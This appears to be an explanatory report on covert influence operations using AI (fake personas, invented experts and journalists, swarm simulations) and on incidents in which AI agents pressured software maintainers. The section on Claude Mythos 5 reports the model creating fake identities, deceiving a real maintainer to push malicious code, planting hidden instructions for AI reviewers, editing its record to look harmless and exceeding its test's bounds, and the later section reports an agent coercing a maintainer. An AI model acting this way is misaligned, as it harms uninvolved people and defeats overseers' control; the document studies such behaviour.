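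A document these operators gave ChatGPT recommended believable everyday personas, backup accounts, and keeping the accounts' activity separate so that Facebook wouldn't notice coordination. It also recommended that the accounts interact to spread one another's messages, but each interaction leaves a public record that makes the accounts more likely to be exposed together.

In the second campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", X accounts posted ChatGPT-generated comments and cartoons about American trade policy. A second group of X accounts falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data, in text that did not come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI connected the two groups because accounts in the second had reposted the first, and because accounts from both had quoted the same unrelated person's tweet within a few hours. A search for matching text would not have connected them. Every account that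 quoted the tweet looked fake, was created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. X appears to have suspended all of these accounts without OpenAI's help.

One "Tech and Tariffs" account had shared images about the president of the Philippines that an earlier Chinese operation had also used, but OpenAI treated this connection as inconclusive. Anyone can copy an image, so shared images are weaker evidence than a pattern of reposts.

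Old accounts can look more trustworthy than new ones, but reusing them also creates links between campaigns. In January 2025, one X account sent nine replies, including insults, to a tweet by the Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li. It then posted nothing until November, when it returned with five tweets that used the anti-Takaichi hashtag. This let OpenAI connect two campaigns ten months apart.

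Most posts from "Tech and Tariffs" received little or no response, and OpenAI rated the campaign Category 1. OpenAI also found no evidence that "Data Center Bandwagon" had meaningfully spread beyond its own accounts. The operators of both campaigns tried to avoid detection, but this mattered less than their failure to attract readers.

### Operations that came back

Operators can also adapt after being exposed. "Stop News", a Russian operation that OpenAI first exposed in October 2024, came back with the same fake news outlets but different methods. It used far fewer of the AI-generated images that earlier reports had drawn attention to, and added short videos with an AI newsreader. According to OpenAI, these videos had between 87 and 63,300 views on TikTok. The operation's main X account for Africa had only 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets.

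Other operators switch to a different AI supplier. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that Anthropic had disrupted an operation linked to the same actor as "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had stopped the year before. The companies made the connection because both published details. When an operator switches to an open model on its own computers, there is no supplier to publish such details.

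### AI swarms in theory and simulation

Researchers worry that groups of AI agents could avoid many of these mistakes. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

- keep persistent identities and memories,
- coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone and content,
- adapt to people's responses in real time,
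- operate with little human oversight, and
- can work across platforms.

Such agents would not share the repeated phrases and posting times that many detection systems look for. They could also spend months taking part in a community before promoting anything, which might give them the audience that new accounts lack. Schroeder and colleagues describe the resulting harms as possible, depending on how platforms and governments respond.

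They also suggest that some operators might welcome exposure, because news of fake accounts makes people distrust real ones.

Most direct evidence about swarms comes from simulations. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) studied whether AI agents running an influence operation would coordinate by themselves. According to USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026), the researchers built an imitation of X in which ten agents promoted a fictitious candidate and 40 played ordinary users. The campaign agents coordinated without human direction, and a version with 500 agents gave consistent results. The study is evidence that language models can organise a campaign, but the audience was also made up of language models.

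Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, measured effects on a simulated audience. Their main experiments had 10,000 simulated civilians and 1,000 operators, and they compared each run with an identical one without operators. A civilian's attitude changed according to factors including how persuasive another model judged a post to be, how much the civilian trusted its source, and how often they had seen it before. On a scale from 0 to 10, the campaigns raised trust in Russia by 0.13 points and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34 points.

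These effects are small given that there was one operator for every ten ordinary users. At that ratio, a campaign on a platform with 100 million ordinary users would need ten million operators. The simulation also has no moderators looking for fake accounts, so it can't show how long such a network would last. Olejnik and colleagues say that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

None of the real networks described here clearly meets the definition of a swarm. The fox8 accounts were automated but seemed to follow fixed rules, and the Chinese police operations relied on hundreds of people. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on risks to democracy in Africa, proposes treating swarm behaviour as a matter of degree. Researchers would separately measure how much a network keeps stable identities, adapts to feedback and divides up its own work. The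 paper suggests they could also look for human editing, and for changes in who does what after a platform intervenes, to help distinguish a largely autonomous network from people using AI.

But the lack of a confirmed swarm is weak evidence that none exists, because the methods that found these networks relied on repeated text, carelessly run accounts or operators telling ChatGPT about their work. The team behind Botometer warns in an article for Stuff (2026) that open models have become more powerful while platforms have relaxed or abandoned moderation.

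### The operations nobody reports

Published cases include only the operations that somebody caught, so it is hard to judge from them how fragile influence operations are in general. Suppose that 80 of 100 operations are careless and 20 are careful. If investigators caught and published 40 of the careless ones but only one of the careful ones, readers would conclude that nearly all operators make obvious mistakes, even though a fifth of them don't.

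If careful operators also reach more people, the published cases will understate how well influence operations work. But operations with large audiences have more readers who might report them and more journalists and researchers looking at them, which would make successful operations more likely to be published. The published cases don't show which effect is larger.

Company reports are also incomplete, because each company sees mainly the people who use its own products. OpenAI learned about the Chinese police operations only because one user wanted help editing status reports. If that person had used a Chinese model for the editing too, OpenAI might have found some of the posts but would not have known about the 300 operators or the unit's 50,000 posts.

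Comparisons within a single operation suffer less from this problem. OpenAI knows about the six "Fish Food" tweets only because it caught the operation, but its detection doesn't explain why one tweet had thousands of times as many views as another. The Reddit experiment avoids the problem because the researchers disclosed how many accounts they had started with. An outside count of banned accounts would have left out the ones that survived.

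## Fake experts and research institutes

New fake accounts usually lack readers, but an operator can get articles into publications that already have them. Bot Mutiny reports that among the 30 covert influence operations OpenAI has exposed, those that placed content in real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. To place an article, an operator needs an author or institute that an editor will accept, and that identity may have to remain believable for months.

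A chatbot in a romance scam can make a new mistake in every message, but a fake expert can have a single flaw, such as a doctorate his university never gave him. That flaw is there from his first article, and better writing can't fix it. Whether he is exposed depends mainly on how many people check his credentials and what they do with what they find.

### Dr Manuel Godsin

Manuel Godsin was supposedly a political analyst with a doctorate from the University of Bergen in Norway and a job at the "International Centre for Political and Strategic Studies". OpenAI found his name on 53 articles, many on African news sites. One praised Russia's presence in the Central African Republic, and another accused a British charity of stirring up protests in South Africa. According to Vanguard, a Nigerian newspaper, one of South Africa's largest media groups published his work as serious analysis, and other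 sites, including MSN, then republished it.

OpenAI calls the operation behind him "No Bell", after an article that proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize to annoy Donald Trump's team. Its ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, was the one who tried to keep em dashes out of articles about African politics. The user mostly wrote prompts in English but sometimes pasted in Russian instructions from a manager, with edits and detailed comments on the drafts. ChatGPT wrote the text, but people decided what it should argue and whether it was good enough. Many of the resulting articles appeared under Godsin's name, though OpenAI does not say that ChatGPT wrote all 53.

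OpenAI searched for Godsin in Norway's national research database and the Bergen university library and found nothing. An editor could have searched the library catalogue in a few minutes. His photograph appeared on a Russian networking site for lawyers, on the profile of a St Petersburg law student who had apparently posted it in the 2010s. The missing records and another man's photograph are hard to explain innocently together, though a missing record alone might be a clerical error.

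Before OpenAI published its findings in February 2026, an online report had already stated that Godsin did not exist. OpenAI began its own investigation after a lead from Meta. It banned the ChatGPT account, and Meta removed Facebook pages on which the user's content had appeared. OpenAI does not give dates for Godsin's first and last articles, so it is unclear how long the persona was in use or whether the earlier report led any outlets to stop publishing him.

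Russian operators have kept up such identities without AI. Graphika's *Umbrae Ex Machina* dates their use of invented reporters and experts in African media to 2021 or earlier. Al Jazeera's *The ‘ghost reporters’ writing pro-Russian propaganda in West Africa* describes one of them, a supposed military expert called Dongobada. His first article appeared in February 2021, and he had no academic publications or links to any university or think tank.

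Some outlets also had a financial reason not to check whether an author existed. In *Africa’s Ghost Reporters*, published by the American University in Bulgaria, an investigator describes about 200 articles published in French-speaking Africa by apparently fictitious authors. Middlemen had paid local media in Togo and Burkina Faso to run them. OpenAI does not report any such payments for Godsin's articles.

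### The International Burke Institute

The International Burke Institute presents itself as a community of experts in Israel. Its website dates from February 2025, but Quiroz-Gutierrez found nothing published there before October 2025 (*OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, 2026). So it had been publishing for about ten months when OpenAI exposed it in August 2026.

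OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) examined 36 articles that the website linked to named experts. Thirty-four were copies of work published elsewhere, some of it years old and some credited to the wrong people. For example, the site attributed an article on migration to Kate Howell, supposedly an expert at the Migration Policy Institute in Washington, but Howell is a professor of food science in Australia. One of the article's real authors is Kate Hooper, so somebody may have confused the two names.

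ChatGPT didn't write any of these articles or produce the institute's "sovereignty index", which favoured Russia, or the country reports that went with it. The operators, who very likely worked from Russia, used it mainly for social media posts promoting the website. They also used it for replies to Substack users, German-language posts on Telegram, and logos for a dozen Telegram channels. They told it to remove any sign that the writer was Russian.

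The text that didn't come from ChatGPT revealed more about its origins. An article about Germany called the country's "traffic-light" coalition "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, so the phrase probably came from a machine translation. A Telegram channel that posed as an American news outlet promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

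Copying real research avoids slips like these, but anyone can find the original. Of the 36 articles, 34 were copied, so a reader who picked two at random and searched for a sentence from each would have had only a one-in-630 chance of picking no copies. Real institutes also republish articles with permission, so a copy doesn't prove deception, but a food scientist's name on a paper about migration should have raised questions.

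The people whose names the site used were in an even better position to notice. Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the list of experts included at least three current or former staff of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, none of whom had heard of the institute. Another listed expert learned of it when Quiroz-Gutierrez contacted her. Two others had died before the institute existed. The website also claimed UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, as a partner, which UNICEF denied.

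The flaws were numerous and easy to confirm, yet they lasted for months. This is weaker evidence that readers don't check than it first appears, because there may have been hardly any readers. Typical posts got few views, and the institute's own accounts had few subscribers. The Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but only some of the channels promoted the institute.

OpenAI found the institute when its investigation of the AI-generated posts led to the website. After the exposure, Meta acted against related activity on Facebook and Instagram. Brandt reports that Meta also found attempts to place invented papers by fictitious authors on academic hosting sites.

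The institute's website stayed online and continued to publish after the exposure, and an unsigned statement rejected the allegations. Somebody replaced Howell's name with Hooper's. OpenAI said that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but it could not establish how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

### Iran's invented journalists

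An Iranian operation placed articles under the names of seven fictitious authors. OpenAI named it "Bogus Bylines" in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026. Investigators found almost 100 articles, dated from July 2025 to October 2026, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Most dealt with the Middle East or the conflict between the United States and Iran.

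The operators wrote their prompts in Persian. ChatGPT revised long English articles, adapted them to an outlet's submission rules and drafted the email to the editor. This probably helped the articles get published. Bot Mutiny reports that Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the language "looked and felt and read authentic" enough for legitimate outlets to publish it.

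One of the seven was "Ervin B. Hoskins", supposedly a freelance writer. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes a column in which Hoskins warned readers about the consequences of the war. The *Port St. Joe Star*, a small Florida newspaper, ran it on September 22, 2026, with a portrait of him. OpenAI's online verification page identifies the portrait as made with OpenAI's image tools, according to *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that includes material from The Washington Post.

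The same article gives the best account of why an editor didn't check who the author was. David Adlerstein, the newspaper's publisher, received the column from PeaceVoice, a small organisation in Oregon that had been sending him material for years. He rarely used its columns, because most of his readers are conservative, but he found this one thoughtful and not a harsh attack on Trump. He saw no need to look into the author because he knew PeaceVoice, so the operators only had to get PeaceVoice to accept Hoskins.

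The political site Daily Kos published Hoskins in a community section that staff don't review before publication. Middle East Monitor, a British website, published at least 21 articles under several of the false names. An outlet that has published an author repeatedly is unlikely to start investigating them, and the earlier articles make the author look more established to everyone else.

Articles kept appearing after the operation was partly discovered. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) notes that another of the seven names, "Michael Harrison", had come up in March 2026, when Meta shut down an Iranian influence campaign. By August, OpenAI had banned all the operation's ChatGPT accounts. The Hoskins column appeared in Florida a month later, and the last known article came out in October. Editors may have been publishing earlier submissions, or the operators may have switched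 to another model, but in either case losing ChatGPT didn't make the published identities less believable.

The public report had more effect on the outlets. Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor said they had removed the articles and were reviewing their procedures, and PeaceVoice tightened its ban on AI-written submissions. A stricter ban might not have caught Hoskins, because the main deception was that he didn't exist.

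Markos Moulitsas, the founder of Daily Kos, described a harm that removing the articles does not undo. Members of the site already accuse people they disagree with of being bots, and now they can point to a real case.

### Real researchers under an invented director

The Russian operation that OpenAI calls "Dark Clark" employed people who would pass a background check. Its Social Research Center described itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. Operators in Russia appear to have controlled the center through a persona named Mia Clark. Under that name, they hired researchers in Latin America, paid their salaries and directed their work, according to Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*.

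OpenAI identified more than 60 articles from the centre, many of them original research. It concluded that the staff did not know they were working for Russians and did their research in good faith. An editor who phoned a staff member would have reached a real person who could answer questions. A search for copied text would have exposed the Burke Institute, but it would mostly have found nothing in the centre's articles.

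The employees still had to believe the false identity, though they dealt with Clark repeatedly and may have seen more of her than any reader did. But few people investigate an employer who is paying them. In terms of the survival formula, the operators had moved most of the risk from thousands of readers, any of whom might check Clark's identity, to a few employees whose pay gave them a reason not to check.

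OpenAI called this "the most complex attempt to run a front identity" it had disrupted (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). Yet the operators used ChatGPT mainly for internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them generating campaign material with its models. The exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for fake audio recordings, some of which circulated online.

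The operation's hoaxes were much easier to detect than its institute. In March 2026, fact-checkers at Lupa Media examined a TikTok video that falsely accused Ecuador's government of using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. In May, during protests in Bolivia, the operators released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off La Paz's water supply. The government denied this.

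These corrections ended individual stories but not the operation. Proving that a recording is fake doesn't show who made it, and the operators were still releasing hoaxes two months after the Ecuadorian video was exposed. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reports that OpenAI's findings added information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. The operators could therefore discard a false story and release another, as spammers do with accounts.

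### Whether anybody checks

One explanation for the long life of these identities is that editors and readers rarely check them. Another is that people do check, but tell nobody. Suppose each new outlet has a chance c of checking an author, that a check always reveals the truth, and that an editor who discovers it has a chance r of making it public. The chance that the identity survives contact with n outlets is

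(1 − cr)ⁿ

This has the same form as the formula for a conversation, with outlets in place of turns. Suppose one outlet in five checks an expert's identity. If every editor who finds a fake warns others, a fake identity has about a 7% chance of getting through twelve outlets without a warning. If only one such editor in twenty warns others and the rest just delete the email, the chance is 89%. When an editor only deletes the email, the operator loses that placement and tries another outlet.

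Long survival shows that c × r is small, but not which factor makes it small. The relevant count is closer to the number of outlets than to the number of articles. OpenAI counted roughly a dozen outlets for the almost 100 Iranian articles, so most of those articles went to editors who had already accepted one.

Adlerstein's account is direct evidence that a responsible editor may not check. The African outlets that took money didn't check either. Somebody did recognise that Godsin was invented, Meta came across Harrison, and fact-checkers caught hoaxes from Dark Clark, but it isn't clear that any of these findings reached the next editor who needed them. No journal or newspaper keeps a shared list of invented authors that an editor in Florida would think to consult.

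The cases also leave out editors who rejected a pitch. If the Iranian operators sent 1,000 pitches to place 100 articles, nine out of ten failed, some perhaps because an editor had looked up the author. If they sent only 120, almost no editors looked up the author. OpenAI saw ChatGPT drafting pitches but publicly reported only the successes, so outsiders can't tell which scenario is closer to the truth.

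The evidence therefore supports the claim that a flaw that a five-minute search would reveal can last for months, and in the Iranian case for more than a year, when editors rely on somebody they trust or don't review submissions at all. Some people do check, but the flaw can still persist if whoever finds it has no easy way to warn others.

### Reports to the boss

OpenAI published all four cases, and in two of them its strongest evidence came partly or wholly from material readers could not see. It linked Dark Clark to the Social Research Center because the operators had used ChatGPT for reports that discussed wage scales and hiring and firing decisions. OpenAI inferred from these reports that the operators probably ran the centre, rather than just working for it or watching it, which articles on the Indian diaspora would not have revealed.

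The operators were probably more careful with articles meant for the public than with reports to their managers. An article sent to an editor must not reveal where its author is, but an internal report is useful only if it describes plainly what the team did. A report may also mention several campaigns with no visible connection, so it can expose them together even if the operators kept their accounts, names and writing styles separate.

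Other operators have given themselves away like this, including the Chinese police operative whose status reports OpenAI read. The operators of "Sneer Review", who had generated comments on their own posts, also used ChatGPT for a performance review detailing how they had set up and run the operation (KPBS, 2025). The behaviour OpenAI saw on social media closely matched the procedures in the review, which is good evidence that it was accurate.

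Payment records can serve the same purpose. Lautman describes an investigation by the research group INPACT into Politology, a Russian influence organisation that grew out of the network of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenary group. INPACT found subscription invoices showing that Politology had paid for ChatGPT and Claude, but did not establish whether those accounts were connected to Dark Clark.

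An operator can avoid this kind of exposure by writing its reports without AI or with an open model. The Burke Institute's articles were beyond OpenAI's view, and OpenAI found them only because the operators used ChatGPT to advertise them. All four cases come from OpenAI, so they can't show how often account records expose a front compared with background checks by outsiders.

### Claimed success and confirmed effects

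Internal reports are better evidence of what operators did than of what they achieved, because employees have more reason to invent successes than details such as a salary scale. OpenAI found that Dark Clark's operators sometimes took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and warned that their claims "cannot be taken at face value".

| Operators' claim | What investigators could establish |
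|---|---|
| Schools in Lima obeyed a fake email from education officials, held events about the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera and sent back photographs (Dark Clark) | Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted |
| The team was responsible for a false story about Argentina's president buying Cartier collars for his dogs, and for graffiti against him (Dark Clark) | Earlier investigations had linked both to Politology; OpenAI could not determine whether the same organisation was involved |
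| Comments had reached large numbers of viewers (Bogus Bylines) | The figures counted views of the posts that the operators commented on; their own comments usually got a few likes, many from the operation's own accounts |

The Peruvian case is the best-supported success, but the claim that schools obeyed comes from the operators. The press coverage is public, and it was the part that mattered most to a campaign aimed at Ukraine's reputation, because it tied a provocation in Lima to an old dispute between Poles and Ukrainians.

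Dark Clark received OpenAI's first Category 5 rating on the Breakout Scale. OpenAI put the Iranian articles in Category 4 and the Iranian comments in Category 2. It rated "No Bell" at the low end of Category 4 and the Burke Institute at the low end of Category 3. Of the four operations, Dark Clark spread furthest, and it had borrowed real researchers and provoked real officials. The Burke Institute, which copied its research and had to advertise itself, spread least. With only four cases, this pattern may be a coincidence.

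One outlet that ran the Iranian articles had nearly two million Facebook followers, but Johnson reports that the articles often drew few comments or reactions, and most of those followers may never have seen them. The Bolivian government's denial shows that it took the fake recording seriously, but not how many people in La Paz believed that their water was about to stop. Some of them may have first heard the claim from the denial.

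## AI agents that pressured software maintainers on their own

People planned the scams and influence operations described above, even where a model wrote every message. In July 2026, however, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 began deceiving strangers while working on a technical task, though no one had told it to. It was trying to get malicious code into a public software project, and it invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept.

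### The order of events

To test how well models could break into computers, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small simulated network. AISI had allowed internet access so the model could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. According to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026), an error in the instructions prohibited the intended route, which made the task very difficult or impossible to solve within the rules.

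After its permitted attempts failed, the model noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, a website where programmers publish and review code. It picked a project that it thought the machine downloaded software from. The project's developers had nothing to do with the test.

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of what followed. The model got around GitHub's sign-up checks, proposed a change containing malicious code, and emailed the maintainers while posing as a human user. An outside developer used an isolated environment to run other code that the model had uploaded, and warned the maintainers that it was malicious.

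The model persisted, telling a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair," as Constantin reports. It created a second identity and used it to email the maintainers in support of the change and to endorse the change in the public discussion. Willison says this second identity pretended to have reviewed the code.

When a reviewer pointed out problems, the model called them an "honest mistake" and appeared to correct them while trying to add the malicious code again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). UK AISI's *Incident Report* adds that the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

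The maintainer refused the change, but Mythos 5 kept pressing until it used up its token budget, the amount of text it was allowed to process, and the run ended.

AISI found out on July 28, when its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped all related tests within an hour, which contained the wider problem, but the token limit seems to have ended the approach to this maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

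The alert led AISI to review all 122 runs of the test, across seven models. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs, nine of which used Mythos 5 and one OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one run, an agent had left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used them. Sharing accounts saves each agent from creating its own, but it also links the agents' activity, just as reposts linked fake accounts run by people.

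### Why the attempt failed

The agents made requests that a suspicious person could check, and nothing in these accounts suggests that their messages failed because they were badly written. Unlike the excuses for forgotten names in the WhatsApp experiment, the "honest mistake" came with code that a reviewer could read and run, and that code was unsafe whatever the excuse.

The discussion was also public, so the maintainer didn't have to spot the danger alone. If, for example, each person who saw a proposed change had a one in ten chance of testing the code, a maintainer working alone would miss the problem 90% of the time, while ten readers would all miss it only 35% of the time. A programmer proposing a change to a public project usually can't move the discussion to a private chat the way scammers do.

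It is unclear whether the maintainer would have refused without the outsider's warning. UK AISI credits both of them, along with "caution around AI-generated code", which suggests that somebody may have suspected that an AI was involved. It also warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance. A project with one tired maintainer and few readers might have accepted the change.

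The model had earlier chosen an unrelated project without properly checking that the test machine used it. Even if the maintainer had accepted the code, the model would probably still have failed its task, and other people who downloaded the software could have been harmed. An agent's errors can therefore make its plan fail without protecting the people it tries to influence.

The people who noticed the deception blocked the code, but Mythos 5 responded to the public accusation with another fake person. A human con artist might have left at that point, for fear of being traced or to spend the time elsewhere. For Mythos 5, continuing required only more tokens, and the new identity had no record of the earlier failure. But a new account that appears just after a warning and praises the disputed code may make readers more suspicious.

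The model also tried to plant hidden instructions where the developers' AI coding assistants might read and follow them. XenoSpectrum reports that in five of the eight other runs Anthropic examined, Mythos 5 expected an AI to review its code and tried to steer that reviewer. An AI assistant might follow an instruction that a person would find absurd, so a project that relies on one to check contributions can't assume it will be as hard to fool as this maintainer was.

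### Whether the model chose to deceive a real person

AISI did not tell the model to deceive anyone or to avoid social engineering. It attributes the deception to the model's persistence in a task that it could not otherwise finish. The faulty instructions don't fully explain the deception, because the model behaved the same way in some runs where it had what it needed. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters started attacking real targets.

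The model called the people it was pressuring "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated whether it had reasonable grounds for this by restarting the task just before the model submitted its malicious change. They used a simulated internet so that the model could not reach anyone.

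Agents on long tasks regularly replace their full record with a summary. The researchers added to that summary as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four of these additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and even then it attacked in three of 25 runs.

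The model also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI. Human programmers use such assistants too, so the file was no evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to complete the task, but they lack the information about the model's training needed to confirm it.

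Such reasoning can also mislead whoever is supervising the agent. In a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's monitoring program would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning appeared to justify its actions.

### Replays from different points

Bot Mutiny gives the results of Anthropic's own replays, which had no real internet access. In replays that started early in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. When Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people, the figure fell to 13%. In replays that started midway through the attack or later, the model stopped by itself only 2% of the time, and 5% of the time when the edited transcript showed that the developers were real.

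Timing may explain why adding one thought had so much effect in Anthropic's replays while 16 edits had none in AISI's. Anthropic added the thought before the model had committed to the attack, whereas AISI made its edits when the malicious change was ready to submit. The two teams also edited different things, so timing may not be the whole explanation. Anthropic suggests that the attack gained a kind of "momentum". This resembles the self-conditioning seen in long tasks, except that here the earlier steps made the model more persistent instead of less competent.

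The best time to prevent such incidents is therefore during the agent's early steps. A warning may work when an agent first looks up a stranger's project but fail after the agent has created two fake identities.

### Newer models

Anthropic also replayed the incident with some of its later models, among them Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and one for internal research. Depending on the model, they launched the same attack in 0% to 13% of replays. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios, each beginning after several failed attempts at a cybersecurity challenge. They measured how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and analysed why the models stopped before doing so in the other cases.

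| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
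| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, the obstacle was often technical. In one run it could not get an email account or pass GitHub's sign-up test, so it never had an identity it could use to persuade anyone. A low attack rate is less reassuring when it results from such barriers than when it results from refusals, because a more capable model may get past the barriers. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but its successors did so in 7% and 32% of runs. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra's attacks also included creating fake identities.

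Anthropic's later models behaved better, but it is hard to tell why. They were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that the scenario was a test, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might not behave well in ordinary use. Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while AISI says it can't separate the two explanations.

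GPT-6 Astra's 32% may instead overstate what it would do to real people, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. An AI also simulated everyone these models approached, so none of the rates measure how often a human maintainer would have given in.

### An article attacking a maintainer

Early in 2026, another agent publicly pressured a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on its user's behalf. After the maintainer rejected its code, the agent published an article attacking him personally. Anthropic calls this the "MJ Rathbun incident" and describes the article as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision.

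Anthropic also calls the agent autonomous, but even an autonomous agent has instructions from the person who set it up. That person might have asked it only to contribute code, told it to fight rejections, or approved the article before it appeared. Only in the first case would the agent have chosen to apply this kind of pressure on its own. Its instructions and its exchanges with that person would be much better evidence than the article, since an aggressive tone could come from either the agent or the person.

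An attack like this can work even if the target knows an AI wrote it. A romance scam ends once the victim learns that the lover is a machine, but a damaging article can appear in search results no matter who wrote it. The threat may still be weaker when readers know an AI wrote the article, because they have reason to discount a program's accusation against the person who rejected its code.

The agent got its article published, so the technical part of this attempt worked and any later failure was in the coercion. The article gave the maintainer no new reason to think the code was good and could only make refusing it more unpleasant. It also invited other people to look at the dispute, whereas Mythos 5's second identity was meant to make the maintainers feel that someone else had already looked.

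Two incidents are too few to estimate a failure rate, even if both count as failures. If agents succeeded in 78% of such attempts, two independent attempts would still both fail about one time in twenty. Both cases also became public because somebody noticed them, whereas a maintainer who accepts malicious code from a convincing stranger may never find out.
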